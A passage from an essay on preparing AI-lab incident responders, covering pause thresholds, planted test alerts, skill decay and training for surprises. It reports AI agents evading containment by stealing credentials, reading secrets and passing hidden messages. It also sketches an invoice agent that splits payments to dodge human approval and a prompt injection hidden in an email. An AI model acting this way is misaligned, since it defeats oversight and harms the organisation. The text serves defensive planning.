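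F in the stopping rule can include lost trust. If each needless stop did another $1 million of damage by making staff slower next time, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.4% to about 2.3%, which is still low. But this assumes that staff keep responding. If they get too many pages, they may stop responding altogether, so the organisation has to keep the list of severe alerts short and combine duplicates. It can also let software impose the first pause, so that a tired engineer's reluctance doesn't delay containment.

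Another objection is that an adversary could deliberately trigger false alarms until staff relax, or use them to force a hospital to switch off a system it needs. The danger is smaller when the suspect is the agent itself, because each alert interrupts the agent's work. Responders should also treat deliberate provocation as an incident. A third alert from the same source usually calls for a longer pause and a closer look, but staff who have grown used to the alerts will be tempted to ignore it. For services that patients or customers depend on, F may be so high that responders should restrict what the system can do before they consider switching it off.

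People also dislike stopping their colleagues' work. An on-call engineer who pauses a system has to face an annoyed researcher the next morning, while a missed emergency harms the whole company and often outsiders. The engineer may therefore wait for much stronger evidence before pausing than would be best for the company. A default pause reduces this pressure because the engineer can follow a rule instead of accusing anyone of running a dangerous experiment. Managers can undo this benefit by complaining whenever a pause turns out to be needless.

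### Planted test alerts

Many airports try to offset the effects of the rarity of real threats with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines insert a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag learn at once that the threat was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

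Laboratory evidence suggests that planted targets can also improve detection directly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered extra targets among ordinary searches for rare letters. In one of their four experiments, participants found 75.6% of genuine targets, up from 68.0%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at more of the targets but were no better at recognising the ones they looked at. Planted alerts might similarly help responders notice a signal without improving their judgement of what it means.

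Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared planted targets with a system in which two people check every image, keeping the workload equal. Planted targets made people readier to report a target, but in the more realistic of two experiments both hits and false alarms rose, and sensitivity was about the same. Becker and colleagues' participants made too few false alarms for the researchers to calculate d′, a measure of sensitivity, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Lowering the threshold for reporting could by itself help AI incident responders if theirs starts far too high.

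Planted alerts would probably take little staff time. If a team handled 100 severe alerts a year, one of them real, adding 20 planted emergencies would raise the share of alerts that warrant a pause from 1% to 17.5%. If each planted emergency occupied three people for half an hour, the total would be 30 staff hours a year. OpenAI is already adding tripwires and automated probers to test whether its technical controls work, and similar tools could test whether people respond.

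The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Staff might dismiss a real alert as another test, especially if the planted ones look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of their airport's planted images. Based on the ratings, 34% were badly inserted or showed an implausible scenario. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding bombs. Some responders may also resent the tests as surveillance, particularly if a low score brings a penalty. But Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners found their work more engaging with threat projection, so resentment isn't inevitable.

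The mammography study is a good model for using planted alerts. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, and the software did not reveal that a case was planted until a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. An AI lab could tell its staff that planted alerts exist and reveal each one only when a responder orders a pause, before any real work stops. Responders would then have no reason to guess whether an alert was planted, because the correct action would be the same either way.

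Planted alerts are less useful when the emergency is unfamiliar. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two possible targets, people did not get better at detecting the other. Chen and Howe describe earlier experiments in which frequently seeing tools helped people find a different, rare tool, but frequently seeing water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. A lab that plants copies of the July incident will mainly prepare its staff for another July incident. It should plant alerts for every behaviour it wants staff to escalate, and it still needs a rule for events that resemble none of them.

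### Pausing by default

A default pause can work even when responders don't recognise an emergency, because they only have to notice that they can't explain an alert and stop the activity until they can. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a version of this, but the company wrote it for pages from its reasoning monitors. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool, so the rule as published covers neither. Would a rule covering any severe alert have helped?

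Applying the threshold on 27 June would have required staff to decide how sure they were that the agents moving through the company's network were harmless. They could hardly have been 99.6% sure. However, the 0.4% threshold assumes a possible loss of $50 million. Staff who saw only a messy hacking test might have imagined a much smaller loss. If they had put it at $1 million, the threshold would have been about 17%, and letting the test run would have been easier to defend. An organisation therefore needs to decide in advance which behaviours could lead to a severe loss, instead of leaving the estimate to whoever is on call.

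A pause that day would also have let responders inspect Artifactory before the first confirmed case of agents using a plugin to run their own commands. That case came on 29 June, more than a day after the alert, though agents had downloaded a plugin to the server late on 26 June.

On 19 July, an alert at 12:03 UTC pointed to accounts linked to Artifactory. Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, so pausing the right jobs 30 minutes after the alert would have stopped them in time. But staff only later connected the alert with the hacking tests, so at 12:33 they might have had to pause every job that used Artifactory.

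A broader pause costs more, so it needs a higher threshold. In the invented example, the threshold for a pause that wasted $5 million would be about 9%. An unexplained alert about a service that agents had already taken over in late June might well have met even that threshold. Responders could also have taken Artifactory offline, as they did on 5 July, but agents that had already stolen other credentials might have continued.

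Whether the default is affordable depends on how often it stops harmless work. Fifty needless pauses a year at $200,000 each would cost $10 million, which is worth paying if the default prevents a $50 million emergency more than once every five years. Outsiders cannot yet make this calculation for OpenAI because they don't have its alert figures.

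## How emergency skills fade

A default pause only helps if the person on call remembers how to carry it out. Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill during a period without use. A responder who learned in January to freeze an agent's task queue and fumbles it in June is probably showing skill decay.

A skill that seems to have faded may never have been learned properly. For *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2020), Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues recruited 475 American nursing students who all held a certificate in CPR, the chest compressions and rescue breaths that can keep someone alive when their heart stops. On the first test, the groups averaged 55 to 62 out of 100 for compressions and 16 to 23 for breaths, against a pass mark of 75. Nobody had given the students the same test on the day they earned their certificates, so we can't tell how much they had forgotten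 and how much they had never mastered. An AI lab that wants to track decay should therefore test its responders at the end of training as well as recording their attendance.

Knowledge can also go out of date. OpenAI is rewriting its rules on who may stop a system, so a responder who remembers the old rules could now do the wrong thing. And an organisation loses skills when trained people leave.

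In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had no protocol for misaligned behaviour, so forgetting was probably not the main problem. Forgetting matters more now that they are getting procedures they may have to recall a year or two later.

### How much people lose

Researchers usually measure decay with a statistic called d:

d = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

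A d of −1 means that the average score has fallen by one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person.

In the best-known synthesis, published in 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023) reports that Arthur's team found almost no loss within a day of training (d = −0.01) and a very large loss after more than a year (d = −1.40). If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of −1.40 means that about 92 in 100 people who had just finished training would do better than the average person tested more than a year after training.

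The one-year figure rests on little data. About half of the data came from breaks of a week or less, and only 2% from breaks of over a year. A table in Tatel's dissertation gives the loss after a year as −1.27, based on three data points. The losses also didn't grow steadily with time. They averaged −1.52 after one to two weeks but −0.65 after one to three months, presumably because different studies tested different tasks. The synthesis is good evidence that people eventually lose a lot of skill, but a manager can't use it to decide when to schedule a refresher.

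Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, had much more data, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. They estimated that without regular use, accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations per month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, gives predicted accuracy after particular intervals. The percentiles below again assume a normal distribution.

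| Time without regular use | Loss (d) | Average person's percentile among the freshly trained | Share of the training gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.48 | 32nd | 68% |
| 6 months | −0.72 | 24th | 52% |
| 12 months | −1.18 | 12th | 20% |

Only 29 of the 493 breaks in the dissertation's main analysis were longer than six months. Break length explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results between studies, so a particular skill may fade much faster or slower than the table suggests.

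A more serious limitation for AI incident responders is that the analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube or landing an aircraft. Tatel excluded tests in which people only recite the steps of a procedure, and would also have excluded tests of recognising that an AI agent is misbehaving or deciding to halt it.

### Why the estimates may be too low

In 378 of the 1,352 results in Tatel's dissertation, people did better after a break from practice than before it. Most of these results came from breaks of a week or less, when people may still have been learning, but 122 came from longer breaks. People seldom get better at a skill without practicing it, so Tatel looked for flaws in how researchers measure skill decay.

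People relearn a skill while being tested on it. Someone who gets on a bicycle after ten years wobbles at first but soon rides well, and a score averaged over the whole ride hides the wobble. In an emergency, the poor start may be what matters. Researchers often report only an average over several attempts, and Tatel could not always separate out the first attempt.

A study that counts only errors can also miss a loss of skill, because participants who have become unsure may slow down and make no more errors than before. Some participants also practice during the break, for example on a hospital placement, and the researchers don't report it.

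The same flaws could inflate the results of an AI lab's exercises. If the organisers give hints, or score the team on theAI lab's whole exercise, they will miss a slow start. They should record what responders do before anyone helps them, and how long they take to do it.

### Which skills fade fastest

Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on mental tasks (d = −1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and larger losses in accuracy (−1.02) than in speed (−0.33). This is discouraging for incident response, which is mostly mental work and where a wrong command can do real damage. However, Tatel and Ackerman's results suggest that people retain complex tasks better than simple ones, and Tatel's dissertation found that they retain real-world tasks better than laboratory ones. These may be the same effect, because the real-world tasks were also more complex.

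Emergency procedures seem to fade early. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of research on pilots, soldiers and astronauts. In one simulation of a spacecraft launch, people maintained continuous control of the craft moderately well for three months, but their performance of set procedures had deteriorated badly after one month. In a study of instrument flying, people forgot more of the procedures than of the tracking task, and emergency procedures were among those they forgot most.

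The evidence is mixed. Gawron also describes people who learned an 83-step industrial painting process and showed no significant loss after 70 days. Arthur and colleagues found somewhat more decay in continuous tasks than in tasks with a fixed sequence, but suspected this was because most of their continuous tasks were also mental ones. A lab should therefore test how quickly people lose skill at its own shutdown procedure instead of assuming the rate found in aviation.

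People usually recover a lost skill quickly, so refreshers can be short. An early review that Gawron quotes found that people typically needed fewer than half as many practice runs to relearn a skill as to learn it. In another study, commercial pilots whose skills had slipped needed 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air.

### How often to refresh

The best evidence on how quickly emergency skills fade comes from CPR. As with AI emergency response, many people who train in CPR rarely use it. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), a set of guidelines on resuscitation training, reports that CPR skills often decay within three months, but traditional courses retrain people only every one or two years.

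*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson et al., 2019) randomly assigned 167 participants to practise at one of four intervals and tested everyone after a year. Participants counted as excellent if they got the depth, rate and release right in at least 90% of compressions over two minutes.

| Practice interval | Participants with excellent CPR after a year |
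|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

The monthly group clearly did best, but the differences among the other groups are small enough to be due to chance. The monthly group also practiced far more, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from shorter gaps and how much from more sessions. Even with monthly practice, about four in ten participants fell short of excellence.

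Oermann and colleagues gave every student four sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and tested them unaided at the start of each one. On the fourth test, average compression scores were 90 for daily practice, 88 for weekly, 83 for monthly and 81 for quarterly. Rescue breath scores varied more, from 88 for daily practice to 68 for quarterly, which was still below the pass mark. The daily group had practised only the day before its last test, so its high score reflects fast learning and is weak evidence of how long the skill lasts. The quarterly score is more relevant to emergencies because it comes from people who had gone three months without a session.

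Some parts of the skill needed no refresher. On the first test, the students placed their hands correctly in at least 95% of compressions but kept an adequate rate in fewer than half. Responders may likewise reliably remember whom to page but forget how to revoke an agent's credentials. Organisers who record each step separately can spend the refresher on the steps that people get wrong.

*Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from practising every three months instead of every six in a trial of 43 Brazilian medical students. Both groups had a median score of 98%, and the researchers concluded that six months may be enough. But the students saw live feedback from the manikin and could count the best of three attempts, so they had a chance to relearn the skill during the test. They had also performed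 CPR on real patients a median of 2.5 times in the six months before the study, which few AI responders could match. The trial was also too small to detect anything but a large difference.

Woollard, Whitfield and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal refresher training intervals for AED and CPR skills*, studied volunteers in England who had already taken an initial class and one refresher. Those who took their next class at 12 months had lost more skill by the time they returned than those who took it at seven months. After the last class, the two groups performed about equally well. A yearly class can therefore restore a skill, but it doesn't help in an emergency that happens shortly before the class.

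### Quarterly and yearly refreshers

If every refresher fully restores a responder's skill, accuracy then fades at the rate Tatel estimated, and emergencies arrive at random times, the average loss on the day of an emergency would be 0.37 standard deviations with quarterly refreshers and 0.72 with yearly ones. Just before the next refresher, a responder on the quarterly schedule would have lost about a third of the training gain, and one on the yearly schedule about four-fifths. Moving from quarterly to monthly refreshers would reduce the average loss only slightly, to about 0.29.

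Anderson and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for monthly practice than this model predicts. Their standard was very high, and a small improvement in average skill can help many more people meet a high standard. Repetition also builds skill, an effect the model doesn't include. Monthly practice may well be worth it for a task on which responders must be nearly perfect, such as shutting down a system that patients depend on. Quarterly practice is probably adequate where a mistake causes a delay of a few minutes.

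Dividing the same training among several sessions, known as spacing, also affects how long a skill lasts. The American Heart Association describes a trial in which some ambulance staff learned paediatric resuscitation in four weekly sessions and others learned it on two consecutive days. Three months later, the weekly group was better at two of three skills, and only the two-day group had lost knowledge.

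Overlearning means continuing to practise a task after learning to do it. A 1992 meta-analysis that Tatel cites found a moderate benefit for retention (d = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of their studies did not report enough to judge. In simulated space missions, according to Gawron, people who had trained for 60 runs lost twice as much skill as those who had trained for 120. But the advantage can wear off. In a tracking experiment, people who had practised for eight hours were no better after two years than those who had practised for one hour. Extra practice at the start can probably lengthen the gap between refreshers, but not replace them.

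Tatel and Ackerman's results suggest that performing a skill occasionally, including in tests, slows its decay. A refresher should therefore begin with retrieval practice, in which responders attempt the skill unaided from memory instead of rereading the material. They should then get feedback and try again. The first attempt is also the best time for organisers to measure what people have forgotten.

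Short refreshers can take little staff time. If 30 responders each spend ten minutes a month practising how to halt a test and revoke its credentials, the total is 60 staff hours a year, compared with 240 for one full-day course for the same people. But the American Heart Association notes a trial in which attendance fell as sessions became more frequent, so responders on a monthly schedule may in practice attend only once a quarter.

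Quarterly exercises also don't guarantee quarterly practice in every scenario. If a lab rotates through four scenarios, such as a stolen model and an escaped agent, each comes up once a year. A responder who attends half of the exercises practises each scenario once every two years on average. Steps that every scenario needs, like declaring an incident, get more practice. The lab should rehearse steps that only some scenarios need separately.

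### Staff turnover

In the earlier example, each team member stays exactly two years and start dates are spread evenly. If the organisation trains everyone once and then stops, half of the team will be untrained after a year. On Tatel's estimate for accuracy, the other half will have kept about 20% of their training gain, so the team as a whole will have kept about 10%.

A yearly exercise would still leave new staff waiting six months on average, so at a typical moment a quarter of the team would never have taken part. With quarterly exercises, the share falls to about 6%. It falls to zero if the organisation trains each newcomer before their first on-call shift, which is easier to arrange for a ten-minute shutdown drill than for an exercise that involves the chief executive.

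People who leave also take knowledge that nobody taught them, such as which internal services agents have abused before. A written account can preserve the facts, but reading it won't teach a newcomer to investigate those services at night. Turnover can also help, since a recruit from another lab or a security firm may have handled emergencies that nobody on the team has seen.

### When AI does the routine work

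Responders may also lose skills because AI takes over the everyday work that kept those skills fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine work, but they have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

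Airline pilots are a good test of how skills fade because autopilots do most of their flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation seemed to keep these thinking skills better. Losing such skills is more worrying for AI responders than for pilots, because responders' work consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking.

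More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. One of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suspected overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

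*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the study was not randomised and that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. For example, clinics may have used AI more for some kinds of patients than others, which would change who was left in the unassisted group. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, interprets that study's results as reassuring. The evidence that AI makes these doctors worse is therefore suggestive but far from conclusive.

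If the effect is real, it is unlikely to be ordinary forgetting, because the doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout. They may have searched less carefully once they were used to a system that marked possible growths. In that case they might recover quickly, perhaps within a few supervised procedures. The detection rate alone can't show whether they lost the ability to recognise growths or looked less carefully.

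Security analysts face a similar change where language models help sort alerts, as at Hugging Face. Analysts used to learn what normal activity looks like by reading hundreds of harmless alerts a week, and they get much less of this practice if they see only the few that a model passes on. Nobody seems to have published a study that tests analysts' unaided work before and after they come to depend on AI, so how much skill they lose, if any, is unknown. A company could find out by having analysts investigate matched sets of old alerts without AI, and comparing a team that has adopted AI with one that hasn't yet.

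Lost skill matters only when the AI is unavailable or untrustworthy, but that is likely to happen in an AI emergency. Hosted models may refuse to help, as they did at Hugging Face, or the company may have to shut down the model its analysts use. It still makes sense for teams to use AI. Suppose a team that depends on AI contains an incident in one hour with it and twelve hours without it, while a team that works by hand every day needs six. Relying on AI is then faster on average unless it is unavailable in more than about 45% of emergencies. It also makes sense for the team to hold some sessions without AI, to bring the twelve hours closer to six.

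### How far this applies to AI responders

No published study appears to have measured skill decay in people who respond to AI incidents. Findings from other fields apply better to some of their tasks than to others.

Of the responders' tasks, shutdown procedures most closely resemble the emergency procedures that pilots and astronauts forgot within months, because both are sequences of steps that people seldom perform. A written checklist can greatly reduce how much responders have to remember, as long as they can still open it after they have cut the network. Typing a command requires little physical skill, so the CPR pass rates should not be used to forecast how well responders will do. The trials are more useful as evidence that a year-old certificate is weak proof of current skill.

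Diagnosis is mental work, so the findings from Arthur and colleagues and from the airline pilots are more relevant. Security engineers practise much of it on ordinary incidents, so those parts probably fade slowly. Those incidents don't train them to recognise that the intruder is the company's own agent. Research on skill decay also offers the least guidance on this part, because few responders have learned it.

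There is even less evidence on incident command, which means assigning tasks and making decisions for the whole response. The American Heart Association cites one trial in which nurses and respiratory therapists improved their teamwork about equally whether they trained in one day or over six months, but the trial measured teamwork only at the end of the course. Engineers who manage ordinary outages keep up some of these skills. Executives and government officials seldom do, though they may have the authority to stop a costly system or warn the public. If an organisation can give frequent refreshers to only some people, there is a good case for including executives despite their seniority.

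Asking people whether they feel ready is a poor substitute for testing them. Gawron describes a study of private and commercial pilots in which neither the pilots' ratings of their own skill nor their written quiz scores were related to how well they flew.

A proper study would train responders to the same standard and then test separate groups after one, three, six and twelve months. Tatel recommends separate groups because an early test gives people practice for the next one. Few companies have enough responders for this. Even with 167 participants, Anderson and colleagues could show only that monthly practice worked better than less frequent practice. Several labs would probably have to run the same test and pool their results.

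## Training for events nobody has seen

Frequent refreshers can keep a skill from fading, but the next AI emergency will probably differ from the one responders practised. Transfer is the use of a trained skill in a situation different from the one where a person learned it. In near transfer, the new situation closely resembles the training, as when an engineer who has practised revoking an agent's credentials does the same on another system with similar commands. Far transfer involves a situation very different from the training. A hospital team that has rehearsed a ransomware attack would need it to deal with an AI system that recommends slightly wrong doses.

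Routine expertise is the ability to carry out a known procedure quickly and correctly, while adaptive expertise is the ability to work out what to do when no procedure fits. OpenAI's staff showed routine expertise when they rebuilt Artifactory on 5 July, but they would have needed adaptive expertise to work out what their own agents were doing.

Some of the most useful evidence on how people learn to adapt comes from airline pilots, who train for emergencies throughout their careers and can safely face realistic ones in a simulator.

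### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented just as pilots practise them in training. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Geven concluded that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills leave this out.

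Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking whether the unfamiliar versions had surprised the pilots. Those versions might also simply have been harder.

Landman's team tested 20 airline pilots on an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift, once with a warning and once without. For the surprise version, the researchers told pilots that a different part of the experiment had begun, and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall started. Half the pilots had the surprise version first. All of them had practised the recovery procedure shortly beforehand.

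| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the standard when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond adequately to the stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, the pilots met 2.3 of the four standards when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. They first responded to the unexpected stall after 4.1 seconds, compared with 2.0 for the expected one, though the distraction caused part of the delay. Every pilot still recovered safely. Many had also fallen short of the standards when they knew the stall was coming, so the researchers could not rule out that more thorough training would protect pilots against surprise.

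The largest drop was in the step that matters most in a stall. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* describes the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in New York State, in which the crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling the control column back.

An AI lab that announces "today we practise an escaped agent" may be measuring much the same thing as the pilots' first test. It has told the responders what the emergency is, and working that out is the hardest part of their job.

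### Startle, surprise and narrowed attention

Startle is a rapid physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what people observe and what they expect. It can occur without startle, and it lasts until they find an explanation that fits. Psychologists call a person's working explanation of a situation a frame, and they call replacing it reframing. Reframing takes effort, and stress makes it harder.

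In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight simulator scenarios, including a lightning strike, an engine failure and a false stall alarm. While flying, they also heard a series of numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even. Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle they reported on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. The researchers suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing.

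The lowest and highest startle scores differ by only about a fifth of a second. That could matter to a pilot close to the ground, but hardly to someone reading logs. A real emergency would presumably startle people more than a simulator does, though. For AI responders, surprise is probably the greater danger because they can work for hours with a mistaken understanding of the situation. The idea that a server had been hacked explained most of what OpenAI's responders saw on 5 July, but it gave them little reason to keep the agents away afterwards.

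Stress can also narrow attention, so that people fixate on one instrument or idea and overlook the rest. In extreme cases, they freeze or deny what is happening. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) examines these reactions in pilots. A security engineer with narrowed attention might spend an hour on the server that raised the alert while agents use stolen credentials elsewhere.

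Airlines have tried to counter startle and surprise with short routines that fit any emergency. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 pilots to calm down, observe, outline the problem and then lead with a plan. Another 12 trained without the routine. In four surprising scenarios, the pilots who had learned the routine made better decisions but did worse at the immediate actions that keep an aircraft under control. Some used the routine at the wrong moment, even though the researchers had told them to fly the aircraft first.

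The order of steps in an emergency response matters. Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) describe a routine called Reset at a major European airline. Pilots first bring the flight path under control. Then they push back in their seats, breathe slowly, relax their muscles and check on each other. Finally, they call out everything they observe. For AI incident responders, the equivalent would be to pause the suspect agents first and then have someone read out all the open alerts, including those that don't fit the current theory.

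In a survey of the airline's pilots, 39% of the 239 who replied had used Reset in a real event, and 87% felt better prepared for one. These figures are self-reported, and pilots who liked the method may have been more likely to reply. Pilots also said the urge to act at once made the routine hard to start, and Blundell and colleagues note that this urge is strongest when people most need to resist it. A colleague can help by asking "Are you OK?", which pilots rated among the most useful steps. An engineer on call alone at night has no colleague there to ask this, which is one reason to page two people for a severe alert. Piras (2023), who studied a simpler routine, wrote that there was still little data on which training for startle and surprise works.

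### Predictable and varied practice

Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested whether a different kind of practice prepares people better for surprises. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most had flown only a little. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with a failed engine or rudder, about half an hour in total.

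Ten of the pilots knew what would fail before each run, and practised one failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the failures alternated, and the researchers varied the timing, the wind and which side failed. After the first run with each failure, these pilots learned what had happened and how to respond.

All the pilots then faced a new combination of failures. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. They had practised dealing with uneven engine power, but not landing with it. If they slowed to the normal landing speed with a lot of power on the good engine, the aircraft would roll uncontrollably. They had to work out that they should land faster, or descend more steeply with less power.

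Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control completely. Three in that group reacted to the roll by adding power, which made it worse.

The study had so few pilots that the true difference in success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points. The test also came soon after practice, so it doesn't show whether the advantage lasts. To check whether varied practice had simply made pilots better at handling surprises in general, the researchers gave both groups a surprise unrelated to their practice, a speed indicator that gradually went wrong. The groups did about equally well, which suggests that the advantage came from learning how uneven power affects an aircraft.

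A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows that not every change to training makes such a difference. *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of teaching stall recovery to 40 pilots. One group flew into the stall and watched it develop, while the other took over after it had begun. The groups differed little in a surprise test, including in their reaction times. However, neither group had unpredictable practice, so the experiment does not test the 2018 result. A larger trial with several months between training and testing would be a better guide for AI labs.

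Research on ordinary learners suggests the same. In error management training, people explore a task with little guidance and treat their mistakes as something to learn from, instead of following steps designed to prevent them. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found a moderate advantage over other training (d = 0.44). On new tasks structurally different from those in training, the advantage was 0.80. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with this training would do better on such tasks than about 79% of the comparison group.

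In most of this research, people learned to use software, and a new task in the same program is still very different from an unfamiliar emergency. Mistakes in software training also do little harm, and the learner sees them at once. A responder who misjudges an AI agent may not find out for days, so an exercise for AI incidents has to supply the feedback that a computer program or a simulated aircraft gives automatically.

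Varied practice can mislead managers because people may perform worse while they are training. In *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, 110 students learned a computer program. Those who learned to avoid errors did better than the others during training but worse on new tasks afterwards. In Landman's 2018 study, the group given varied practice also took longer to identify failures during practice. A lab that judges its exercises by how smoothly they run will tend to choose the kind that prepares people less well.

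### General functions or specific scenarios

Emergency planners can respond to this evidence in two ways. They can train responders in the functions that every emergency needs, such as taking command, communicating, isolating a system and shutting it down. Or they can choose a few likely scenarios and train responders for each in depth.

The first argument for training general functions is that so many things can go wrong. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that automated aircraft can now be in too many different states for "if-then" checklists to cover. AI agents that can write their own code can surely be in even more states. NASA researchers observed that many cockpit procedures deal with the faulty part but do not help the crew manage the whole situation. Teamwork training also seems to work. In a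 meta-analysis of 21 studies, Delise (2010) found that it is associated with more effective teams.

But a team that knows how to shut a system down may still not know which one to shut down. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders spent hours working out which activity had caused the alert, and practice in chairing calls would not have given them the answer.

Psychologists have also questioned for more than a century whether practice on one kind of problem makes people better at very different ones. The evidence from workplaces isn't encouraging. Grossman (2011) cites a 1982 estimate that only 10% of spending on training carries over to the job, and a 2003 meta-analysis in which training affected what people learned much more than how they later behaved at work. The 10% figure is old and concerns money, so it is weak evidence about any particular skill. The unrelated test in Landman's 2018 experiment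 is more relevant. The researchers left open whether general problem-solving skills for entirely new situations exist.

This doubt applies much more to some general functions than to others. Revoking an agent's credentials involves nearly the same actions whatever the agent has done, so it needs only near transfer. A course in "crisis thinking" relies on far transfer, and a lab should want good evidence before paying for one. Command and communication fall in between. Aviation has taught both for decades as part of crew resource management, but it is hard to tell from accident statistics whether this works, because accidents are so rare that a single one can greatly change the rate (Flight Safety Foundation, 1990). AI labs will have the same difficulty while serious emergencies remain rare.

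Casner's 18 pilots responded perfectly to the emergencies they had trained for, which is an argument for training on specific scenarios. Practising a scenario in depth also teaches facts that general training leaves out, such as which internal services agents can reach. Some emergencies also recur. OpenAI's agents soon found a new way to pass messages through the rebuilt Artifactory, and a team that had practised that scenario would have known to look for it.

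The strongest objection comes from the same pilots, who often failed when a familiar emergency took an unfamiliar form. Training can even make people worse at a task, which is called negative transfer. *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* gives the example of a trainee who needs ten extra hours in the air after five hours in a poor simulator. AI incident responders who have only practised against human thieves might replace a stolen password and relax, even if the thief is one of their own AI agents, which would receive the new password automatically.

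The evidence so far supports fixed drills for the actions that stay the same and varied scenarios for diagnosis. A participant at a NASA symposium on emergency training asked whether anyone had grouped similar abnormal events and trained on one event from each group. This would cover a wide range of events efficiently, but Landman's 2018 result suggests that one event per group is too few, because people need to see several versions to learn which features matter.

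### A family of scenarios

These scenarios again involve the bank whose AI agent handles invoices. In each, the agent is authorized to make payments and sends money that nobody approved. The scenarios differ in the cause, the first warning sign, the speed of the incident and the tools that work.

| | The bank's own model | An outside attacker | A supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent has learned to split large invoices so that they fall below the limit for human approval | A criminal has hidden instructions to the agent in an emailed invoice | The company that runs the agent has released an update that misreads some account numbers |
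| First signal | A clerk asks on a Tuesday why one firm received five payments | The payment network sends a fraud alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday | Another bank phones about money it cannot place |
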